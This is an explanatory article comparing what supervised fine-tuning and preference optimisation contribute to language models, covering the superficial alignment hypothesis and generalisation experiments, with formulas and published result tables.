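# What supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation each contribute to a language model: format, memorisation and generalisation

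## The stages of training and what it means to generalise

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which writes fluently and has learned many facts but does not consistently respond to a question with an answer. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on example answers and is called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with responses. Developers then use preference optimisation, which trains the model on judgements that one answer is better than another. Since late 2024, many developers have added reinforcement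 learning in which a program checks whether the answer is right.

The stages use very different amounts of computing. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, while pretraining its base model took 2.8 million. Reinforcement learning's share of computing has grown since then.

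What each stage adds is disputed. A popular summary is that SFT teaches the model the form of an answer, or makes it memorise the examples, while preference optimisation makes good behaviour carry over to new situations. Whether this is right depends on what each stage optimises and what "carry over" means.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Lambert prints a continuation of the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then runs on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a law on internet gambling, so the passage as a whole doesn't read as an answer. Pretraining rewards likely continuations of web text, which often rambles. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because capturing the statistics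 of language is a different goal from doing what a user wants.

SFT starts from pairs of a prompt and an answer that a person, or nowadays more often another model, has written. Trainers wrap each pair in a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

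Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of pairs and $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. The loss is small when the model, given the prompt and the answer so far, puts high probability on the next token of the example. Pretraining uses the same loss. Apart from the data, the main change in fine-tuning is that the sum skips the prompt, so the model isn't trained to predict users' questions.

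The example for the 2006 prompt might be one sentence naming Bush, followed by an end marker. From many such pairs, the model learns to answer the question and then stop. But the loss does not distinguish the features of the sentence that matter from those that don't. The name, the full-sentence form and the length all affect it in the same way, token by token, and it does not directly reward a correct answer in other words.

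Comparisons supply some of what is missing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Their SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs. Suppose two outputs for the 2006 prompt both name Bush, one in a sentence and the other at the head of a page of biography, and the contractor picks the sentence. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, ties that choice to a hidden score $r$ for each answer:

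$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a judge prefers $y_1$, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Trainers fit a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. The resulting model predicts preferences only roughly. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and when Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6%.

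Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights so as to

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the answers are sampled from the model being trained, and researchers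 call such answers on-policy data.

This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which weights each answer's probability under the SFT model by a factor that grows with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. An answer with zero probability under the SFT model stays at zero. Real training only approximates this solution.

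Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to dispense with the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rearranged, it expresses the reward of an answer as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so on substitution the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Write $\rho(y)$ for an answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. Then

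$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)$$

At the start of training both ratios equal 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so for the 2006 prompt the single sentence gains on the page of biography. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Lambert points out that the preferred answer can itself become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster, because the loss depends only on the margin between them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on a fixed set of pairs and samples no new answers during training.

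The newest stage uses a program instead of human judgement to decide which answers earn a reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which presents a fully open set of models and recipes, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples answers as in RLHF, but an answer earns a reward only if the program verifies it. RLVR is typically used for mathematics problems with known solutions. For the 2006 prompt, a program could look for Bush's name, and it would accept both the sentence and the biography. After all these stages, Tülu 3 405B names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

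The same report gives scores for the 405B model after each stage of post-training, a selection of which follows.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, with a model as judge) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
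| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

Preference optimisation helped most with chat but lowered mathematics scores by a few points, a drop that RLVR more than reversed. Factual recall hardly changed. The columns don't isolate each method's contribution, because every stage introduced new data as well as a new loss, and the stages always ran in the same order. The table also has no column for the base model, so it can't show how much SFT added.

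Teachers of the subject usually justify running SFT before preference training on practical grounds. After SFT, the model can handle the chat template, so nobody wastes comparisons on elementary failures. Its answers are good enough to be worth comparing, and it serves as the reference for the KL penalty or for DPO. Preference training then changes how likely the model is to give each of the answers it can already produce. This order isn't mathematically necessary, and practitioners no longer always follow it. As Lambert recounts, DeepSeek R1 went through a first round of SFT, then RLVR, then SFT again on about 800,000 examples, and then more reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples in the second SFT round were filtered from the reinforcement-learned model's own output, so that round passed on what reinforcement learning had already found.

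### Three things people mean by "generalise"

Generalising often means doing well on tasks absent from the training data. InstructGPT's data was over 96% English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could summarise code on request and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. They compared it with GPT-3, which needed more careful prompting for the same tasks, so the finding is evidence for the combined effect of SFT and RLHF and does not show what each contributes. The same paper reports that earlier research consistently found that fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, with no preference data, improves scores on held-out tasks. SFT therefore generalises to some degree in this sense.

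Other researchers hold the skill fixed and change the rules or the wording. For example, they might train a model on a card game in which the jack counts as 10 and test it with a prompt in which the jack counts as 11. Test cases that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and those that differ in a stated way are out-of-distribution (OOD). The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus the OOD score. The gap can mislead on its own, because a model that scores 30 and 25 has a smaller gap than one that scores 90 and 70 but is worse on both kinds of test.

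Others use "generalisation" to mean retention, where training on new material leaves old abilities in place. Early evidence on retention was unfavourable to RLHF. During that stage, InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. Because a method can do well in one of these senses and poorly in another, the claim that "RL generalises better" can't be tested until the sense is specified.

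### Copying a text and clinging to a rule

"Memorise" has a similar problem. In research on privacy and copyright, it mostly refers to verbatim memorisation. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, define this as output that exactly matches a stretch of the training set, and argue that the definition is too narrow. They built a filter that blocked every such match, but lightly altered prompts still extracted the memorised information. The survey *SoK* (2023) defines memorisation as learning that involves little generalisation, and notes that no clear line separates the two. Repeating a fact from the training data takes no generalisation, imitating a person's style takes some, and writing a new story takes a lot.

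The debate over training stages is mostly about models that follow a rule from training when the prompt gives a different one, rather than about verbatim memorisation. Suppose SFT has taught a model to answer every question about presidents in a full sentence with dates. If the 2006 prompt brings back the training example word for word, that is verbatim memorisation. If a user asks about 1995 and wants only the surname, but still gets a full sentence with dates, the sentence is new and the fact is right, but the model has followed the rule from training instead of the one in the prompt.

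*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation in a footnote as producing near-exact copies of training examples. Its main test measures how well a model does after a rule changes. Low scores are good evidence that the model is still following the old rule, but little evidence of whether it copies training examples.

Memorising does not always make a model worse. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model may need to memorise in order to generalise well. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 passes over the data. The model's loss on held-out examples indicated overfitting after one pass, but further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

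### Two claims in one slogan

The popular summary combines two claims. The format claim is that SFT teaches only the form of an answer, while knowledge and ability come from pretraining. Its best-known version is the superficial alignment hypothesis. The generalisation claim is that the later stage, preference optimisation, makes behaviour carry over to new cases. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* hints at both on one slide, which describes SFT as teaching a question-and-answer format and often the repetition of particular token sequences, and preference tuning as making the model "richer and more flexible".

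Either claim could be true without the other. SFT might teach real skills that generalise less well than those learned through reinforcement learning, or it might teach only format and still generalise well because the base model's abilities were already general. Taken strictly, the claims are also in tension. If SFT only selects a format, it should leave the base model's skills intact, so an experiment in which SFT destroys a skill counts against the format claim, even if it supports the generalisation claim.

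There is an intuitive argument that RLHF should generalise better than SFT. Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as imitating good behaviour without learning what makes it good, and RLHF as inferring the goal behind the behaviour and then optimising for it. A goal should apply even in situations that no example covers. But the reward model that represents the goal learns from a limited set of comparisons, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that it can wrongly score inputs unlike those it was trained on. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether RLHF does generalise better.

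Most of the famous experimental evidence involves no human preferences. Chu and colleagues used a program that checked the outcome to provide the reward, which makes their method RLVR, and they began reinforcement learning from a model that had already been through SFT. Later accounts often blur the distinction between RLVR and preference training. Lambert writes that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than instruction tuning, and supports this by citing both a study of preference training by Kirk and colleagues and the verifier-based study by Chu and colleagues. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) draws the same contrast for "RL" in general, based on one comparison across textual and visual tasks, which is evidently Chu and colleagues' study.

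How far such a result extends to preference optimisation depends on why it occurs. RLHF and RLVR both train the model on its own samples. If the benefit comes from that, RLHF should share it, but DPO may not, because it trains on fixed pairs. If the benefit comes from a reward that is never wrong about the answer, a reward model that picks the response humans prefer about 70% of the time is a poor substitute.

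## The case that example answers teach mainly format

A base model has trained on trillions of tokens, while SFT may add only a few thousand example answers. Those who think these answers teach mainly format start from this difference in scale. They argue that the base model can already continue a question with more questions, forum chatter or a careful reply, and that the example answers teach it to pick the careful reply.

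If example answers teach mainly format, a small number of them should be enough. Training on a stronger model's answers should transfer its style but not its knowledge. A tuned model should differ from its base mainly in stylistic words, and a good prompt should produce much the same behaviour in the base model without fine-tuning. Experiments have partly confirmed each of these predictions.

### A thousand examples

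Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The "subdistribution" is one part of the range of text that the base model can already write, such as the part that reads like a helpful reply.

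If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should turn a base model into a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training Meta's base model LLaMA 65B with SFT on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They chose widely varied prompts but kept the answers to one style, because they expected the model to learn style.

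Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than the answer from GPT-4 on 43% of prompts, Claude on 46%, Google's Bard on 58% and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%. GPT-4 therefore won outright on 57% of prompts. The rival systems date from April 2023 and are long obsolete, but the result was striking at the time.

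LIMA also beat LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. This comparison is more informative than the one with DaVinci003 because both models started from the same base model, whereas LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could reflect better pretraining.

Smaller experiments also supported this view. Using a model with seven billion weights, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source made no difference. They also tested LIMA on multi-turn conversation, which its 1,000 training examples did not include, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After they retrained it with 30 added dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model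 to follow a conversation from scratch, so it probably already had the ability.

LIMA learned a format but still generalised. On 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, 45% of its answers were excellent and another 35% were acceptable. This is close to its overall results, though the sample is small.

### Copying a stronger model's manner

LIMA's main result depends on which answers people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer that reads well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how large this problem can be. The researchers used SFT to train models of up to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's.

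However, LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after the imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Adding more imitation data did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also produced a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as a second sample from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, bullet points and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong.

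One result from Gudibande and colleagues fits the format claim less well. When they trained the 13B model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its score on Natural Questions rose from 20 to 27. The model may have learned facts, or it may have learned to give only the bare answer, since the test credits only exact matches. The fall from 20 to 15 is ambiguous for the same reason, because a chatty answer can fail an exact match even when the model knows the fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training clashes with the format of the tests.

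They conclude that fine-tuning mostly trains a model to use knowledge it already has, and warn that example answers beyond that knowledge may train it to guess. A 2024 experiment by Ren and colleagues, summarised in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), led to the similar view that instruction tuning links instructions to what the model already knows and adds little new knowledge.

### Comparing two models token by token

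Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effect of tuning inside each answer. Their method compares a tuned model with its own base model:

1. Give a question to the tuned model and record its answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question plus the answer so far, and rank all possible next tokens by the probability that the base model assigns them.
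3. Find where the tuned model's actual choice falls in that ranking. If it comes first, the position is unshifted. If it comes second or third, the position is marginal. If it comes lower, the position is shifted.

Suppose the tuned model answers the earlier question about 2006 with "The president of the United States in 2006 was George W. Bush" and stops. After "was", the base model would probably also rank "George" first, so this position is unshifted. At the end of the sentence, the tuned model produces an end marker, but the base model would probably continue writing, so this position is likely to be shifted.

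Lin and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of 7B models.

| Tuned model | Later training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Vicuna | SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The end marker comes first in the list of frequently shifted tokens for all three pairs. Others include "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", which set the tone, organise the answer or begin a refusal. Words that carry information are mostly at unshifted positions. For a question about the smallest dog breed, the base model ranked "Chihuahua" first at the relevant point, and it also ranked the breed's weight and length first at theirs.

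The two models also become more alike as an answer goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the token the tuned model chooses ranks, on average, among the base model's top five. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. If a base model already continues a long enough prefix consistently, training has little to correct at later positions, so its updates concentrate on the first few tokens. The derivation covers both SFT and DPO.

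The 5–8% of shifted positions doesn't measure how much the training taught, though. The base model always sees a prefix written by the tuned model, so by the time it ranks "Chihuahua" first, the tuned model has already started answering the question. Without that prefix, the base model might have written something else from the first token. Ranks also don't show changes in probability. A token can rank first both before and after tuning while its probability rises from 30% to 99%, and a model that samples its answers will then behave very differently.

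A low share of shifted tokens doesn't rule out new knowledge either. In a mathematics answer, a single shifted digit can decide whether the result is right. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same classification to models that had undergone further pretraining on specialised material and found that few tokens shifted there too, although the purpose of that training was to add knowledge.

### Three examples in place of training

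If a suitable opening is enough to bring out the base model's knowledge, a prompt might replace tuning. Lin and colleagues tried this with a fixed prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three questions with example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. One answer is a refusal to help torture a friend who stole money, another explains how to question a suspect lawfully, and the last lists types of renewable energy. All three open with a greeting and sound like a polished chat assistant.

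GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 test prompts from 1 to 5. Llama-2-70B scored 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Llama-2-70B-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its SFT version. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below the 4.47 of its chat version.

In one case, when asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the base model Mistral-7B, prompted with URIAL, correctly gave the new name, Meta, while the fine-tuned Mistral-Instruct answered that the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that SFT had caused the model to lose this knowledge. That explanation supports their preference for prompting but counts against the claim that SFT teaches mainly format.

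Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) replied with tests on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Some of their results show where URIAL falls short.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
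|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL beat the tuned model for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their tests. On the second turn it scored below the tuned model in every case, by about four points for GPT-4. This is partly because its three examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below its tuned version.

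Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn with no examples, and 6.99 with URIAL. This partly supports the format claim, because the model could already follow instructions fairly well without tuning. But the base model's scores dropped when Zhao and colleagues sampled more freely, while the tuned model's hardly moved. Tuning had made good answers reliable, which a comparison of top-ranked tokens can miss.

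Zhao and colleagues also gave prompting and SFT the same examples, from 3 to 4,000, to separate the effect of training from the effect of better data. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn, so training on a few thousand examples added little to what a prompt could supply for single questions. On the second turn, SFT was clearly better, and prompting did worse than the base model with no examples. Zhao and colleagues think the prompted model overfits to the style it has just seen.

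### How much of the change is superficial

By 2025, researchers were trying to measure the superficial part of tuning directly. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did so by restricting which weights could change. A language model turns its input into a vector $h$ through many layers, and a final matrix $W$ then converts that vector into a score for every possible next token:

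$$\text{scores} = W h$$

Chen and colleagues froze everything that produces $h$ in a base model and trained only an addition to the final matrix, $\Delta W$. The scores became $(W + \Delta W)h$, and training brought the resulting probabilities as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of the tuned model. This addition can change which words the base model makes likely, but not how it processes the question. Chen and colleagues define whatever the altered model recovers of the tuned model's behaviour as superficial.

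Their main tests used Llama 2 and Llama-2-chat.

| Measure | Base model | Base with new final layer | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score, 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
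| Toxicity score, 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new final layer removed all toxic answers and matched Llama-2-chat on a test of harmful requests. It recovered an average of 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The safety result is good evidence that the base model already contained information about which requests were harmful, because the final layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

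On a word problem about pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new final layer, it set out the steps properly, multiplied each price by the right number and reached \$204, \$160 and \$330, but then gave the total as \$894 instead of \$694. Llama-2-chat got the right answer. Learning the format helped, since writing out the steps brought the model within one digit of the answer, but it didn't prevent the error in addition.

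The remaining gap shows that tuning changed more than the choice of words, but not that it created a new ability. That depends on what counts as a new ability, a question that *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) and other work have since tried to settle.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) found less new content in tuned models' answers to open-ended questions. They first asked why tuned models give less varied answers than base models. On contested questions, such as whether people can inherit genes for talent, Llama-2-chat's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's and more often presented both sides. A single tuned answer often combined points that the base model spread across several samples. Content that a base answer included and the tuned answer lacked was usually unhelpful.

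Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model reproduce the tuned model's answers. Their strongest prompt included example answers from the tuned model and a summary of how that model had answered the question being asked. They measured similarity by overlap in word stems. On one set of questions, the base model's answers overlapped with the tuned model's by 0.33, while the tuned model's answers overlapped with one another by 0.34. On the other set, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They conclude that current methods "capture but do not extend" the base model's useful behaviour.

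The summaries weaken that conclusion because they give the base model the main points of the answer. The experiment shows that the model can write such an answer from those points, but not that it would have produced the same content without them. Lake and colleagues also excluded coding and did not test mathematics, where Chen and colleagues found the largest gap.

*ListQA* (2026) tests models on factual questions whose answers are structured lists. Base models given a few examples in the prompt already had moderate scores for format. Instruction tuning improved those scores only slightly but greatly improved the answers themselves, which is the reverse of what the format claim would suggest. However, the examples in the prompt had already shown the base models the format, so tuning had less of it left to teach.

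Changes inside the network can also be larger than they first appear. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B IT, separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use. The model's activations barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 between those before and after fine-tuning (1 means the same direction). Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into often interpretable features. The similarity between these features before and after fine-tuning fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. Some of the affected features concerned programming, although the task was logical inference.

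This is a reason not to infer a superficial change from similar activations, but it is weak evidence about what SFT first teaches a base model. Gemma 3 1B IT had already been instruction-tuned, so Chopra measured the effect of further SFT on an assistant. The finer breakdown is also based on few features. Programming features made up 40% of those disrupted in the late layer, but that was only four out of ten. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) does compare base models with instruction-tuned ones, and reports that they process repeated items differently, which is hard to describe as a difference in formatting.

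### The hypothesis covers both stages

Zhou and colleagues worded the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about "alignment", and their introduction lists instruction tuning and RLHF together as methods of achieving it. This wording doesn't support the common reading that the hypothesis is about SFT alone and leaves preference optimisation to supply whatever SFT lacks. They presented LIMA as evidence that pretraining matters more than either method. LIMA was trained only with SFT and was competitive with a model trained with RLHF.

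Much of the later evidence also concerns the two stages combined. Lin and colleagues define "alignment tuning" as SFT plus RLHF, and their best-known figure, 77.7% of positions unshifted, comes from Llama-2-chat. Chen and colleagues also used that model, as did Lake and colleagues. If the difference between Llama-2-chat and its base is mostly style, then preference optimisation either contributed mostly style or contributed little. These experiments also can't show which stage produced the deeper part of the model's gain in mathematics, because none of them tested it between SFT and RLHF. Llama-2-chat predates RLVR, so these results are not evidence about that method.

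The closest comparison of the stages is between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, which share a base model. In Vicuna, which had only SFT, 4.8% of positions shifted, compared with 7.8% in Llama-2-chat, which also had RLHF. Many of the same kinds of words shifted in both models. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models learned from different examples. Vicuna's came from conversations with ChatGPT, so part of the style it learned through SFT was a product of ChatGPT's preference optimisation.

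## The case that preference optimisation generalises better

To find out what preference training adds, researchers need to compare models that share a base model and an SFT stage, using test prompts that differ from the training prompts in a known way. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They used human preferences, unlike most experiments cited for the claim that RL generalises better.

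### Reddit posts, news articles and multi-step instructions

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT alone, RLHF and best-of-16, all built on Meta's LLaMA 7B. For RLHF, they trained the SFT model further using PPO with a KL weight of $\beta = 0.05$. Best-of-16 samples sixteen answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It involves no further training, so it gives an idea of what the reward model can do without reinforcement learning.

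For the summarisation task, the SFT model was trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. The test cases were unseen Reddit posts (in-distribution) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (out-of-distribution).

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research project whose SFT stage imitated answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The in-distribution prompts were new but generated in the same way as the training prompts. The two OOD sets were AlpacaEval, which collects prompts from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, whose prompts each contain several steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining each choice.

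GPT-4 was given each prompt with the model's answer and a reference answer, and chose the better one. The references were human summaries for the first task and text-davinci-003's answers for the second. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 chose its answer over the reference.

RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on all five test sets. If "generalises better" means scoring higher on unfamiliar inputs, the claim holds here. But RLHF also scored higher on familiar inputs, so Kirk and colleagues also measured the generalisation gap, which is the drop in score from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. Every method did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by a fairly similar amount. The gaps on AlpacaEval were also about equal. RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions.

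They also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly. RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution prompts, although the gap had shown no difference on AlpacaEval. They therefore write that the gap and head-to-head measures "tell a more nuanced story". In their discussion, they call the results "mixed" after accounting for in-distribution performance, and say that RLHF generalised about as well as SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts.

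They say in their abstract that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift. The evidence for a growing gap comes from Sequential Instructions, and it's not clear that this set is further from the training data than the other test sets. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured the average similarity in content between each test set and the SFT prompts. Sequential Instructions has harder prompts, but it scored 0.150, higher than the in-distribution set (0.134) and AlpacaEval (0.079).

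A second set of experiments used OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes. Kirk and colleagues trained on one part of the Reddit data, such as the shorter posts, and tested on the rest. At the largest size, best-of-N came first, RLHF second and SFT last, both in and out of distribution. Another reward model, trained on the same collection of human comparisons, scored the answers. Its scores probably favoured the two methods that had used a similar reward model to choose or improve their answers.

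### Whether the reward model or the training does the work

On summaries, best-of-16 beat RLHF without changing the SFT model's weights, and it had the same generalisation gap as SFT. Kirk and colleagues attribute the equal gap to the reward model's accuracy, which was 75.8% on Reddit comparisons and 71.6% on news comparisons. People also agree less often about news summaries, so the reward model may not have become worse. If both the SFT model and the reward model had deteriorated on news, their combined losses should have given best-of-16 a larger gap than SFT.

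So on this task, the reward model seems to account for most of the benefit, and the SFT model for the drop on news. On instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16 on every test set, so training added something that selecting from 16 samples did not. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the result reversed. The two tasks differ in several ways, and a different number of samples might have changed the result.

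Janiak and colleagues offer a clearer contrast because their best-of-16 and PPO models used the same reward model. They also started from LLaMA 7B and the AlpacaFarm recipe, and added DPO, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and needs no reference model.

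A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference in factuality, conciseness, safety and "proactivity", which means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. The researchers computed a fifth quality, diversity, separately. The first shift in the table below combines AlpacaEval with BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, and the second combines Sequential Instructions with DataAdvisor, another set of harmful prompts. Gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the five qualities.

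| Method | Average gap, first shift | Average gap, second shift | Harmful requests answered, in-distribution | Harmful requests answered, BeaverTails | Harmful requests answered, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 | 19.8 | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 12.1 | 4.7 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
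| KTO | 16.8 | 15.2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 19.6 | 16.2 | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

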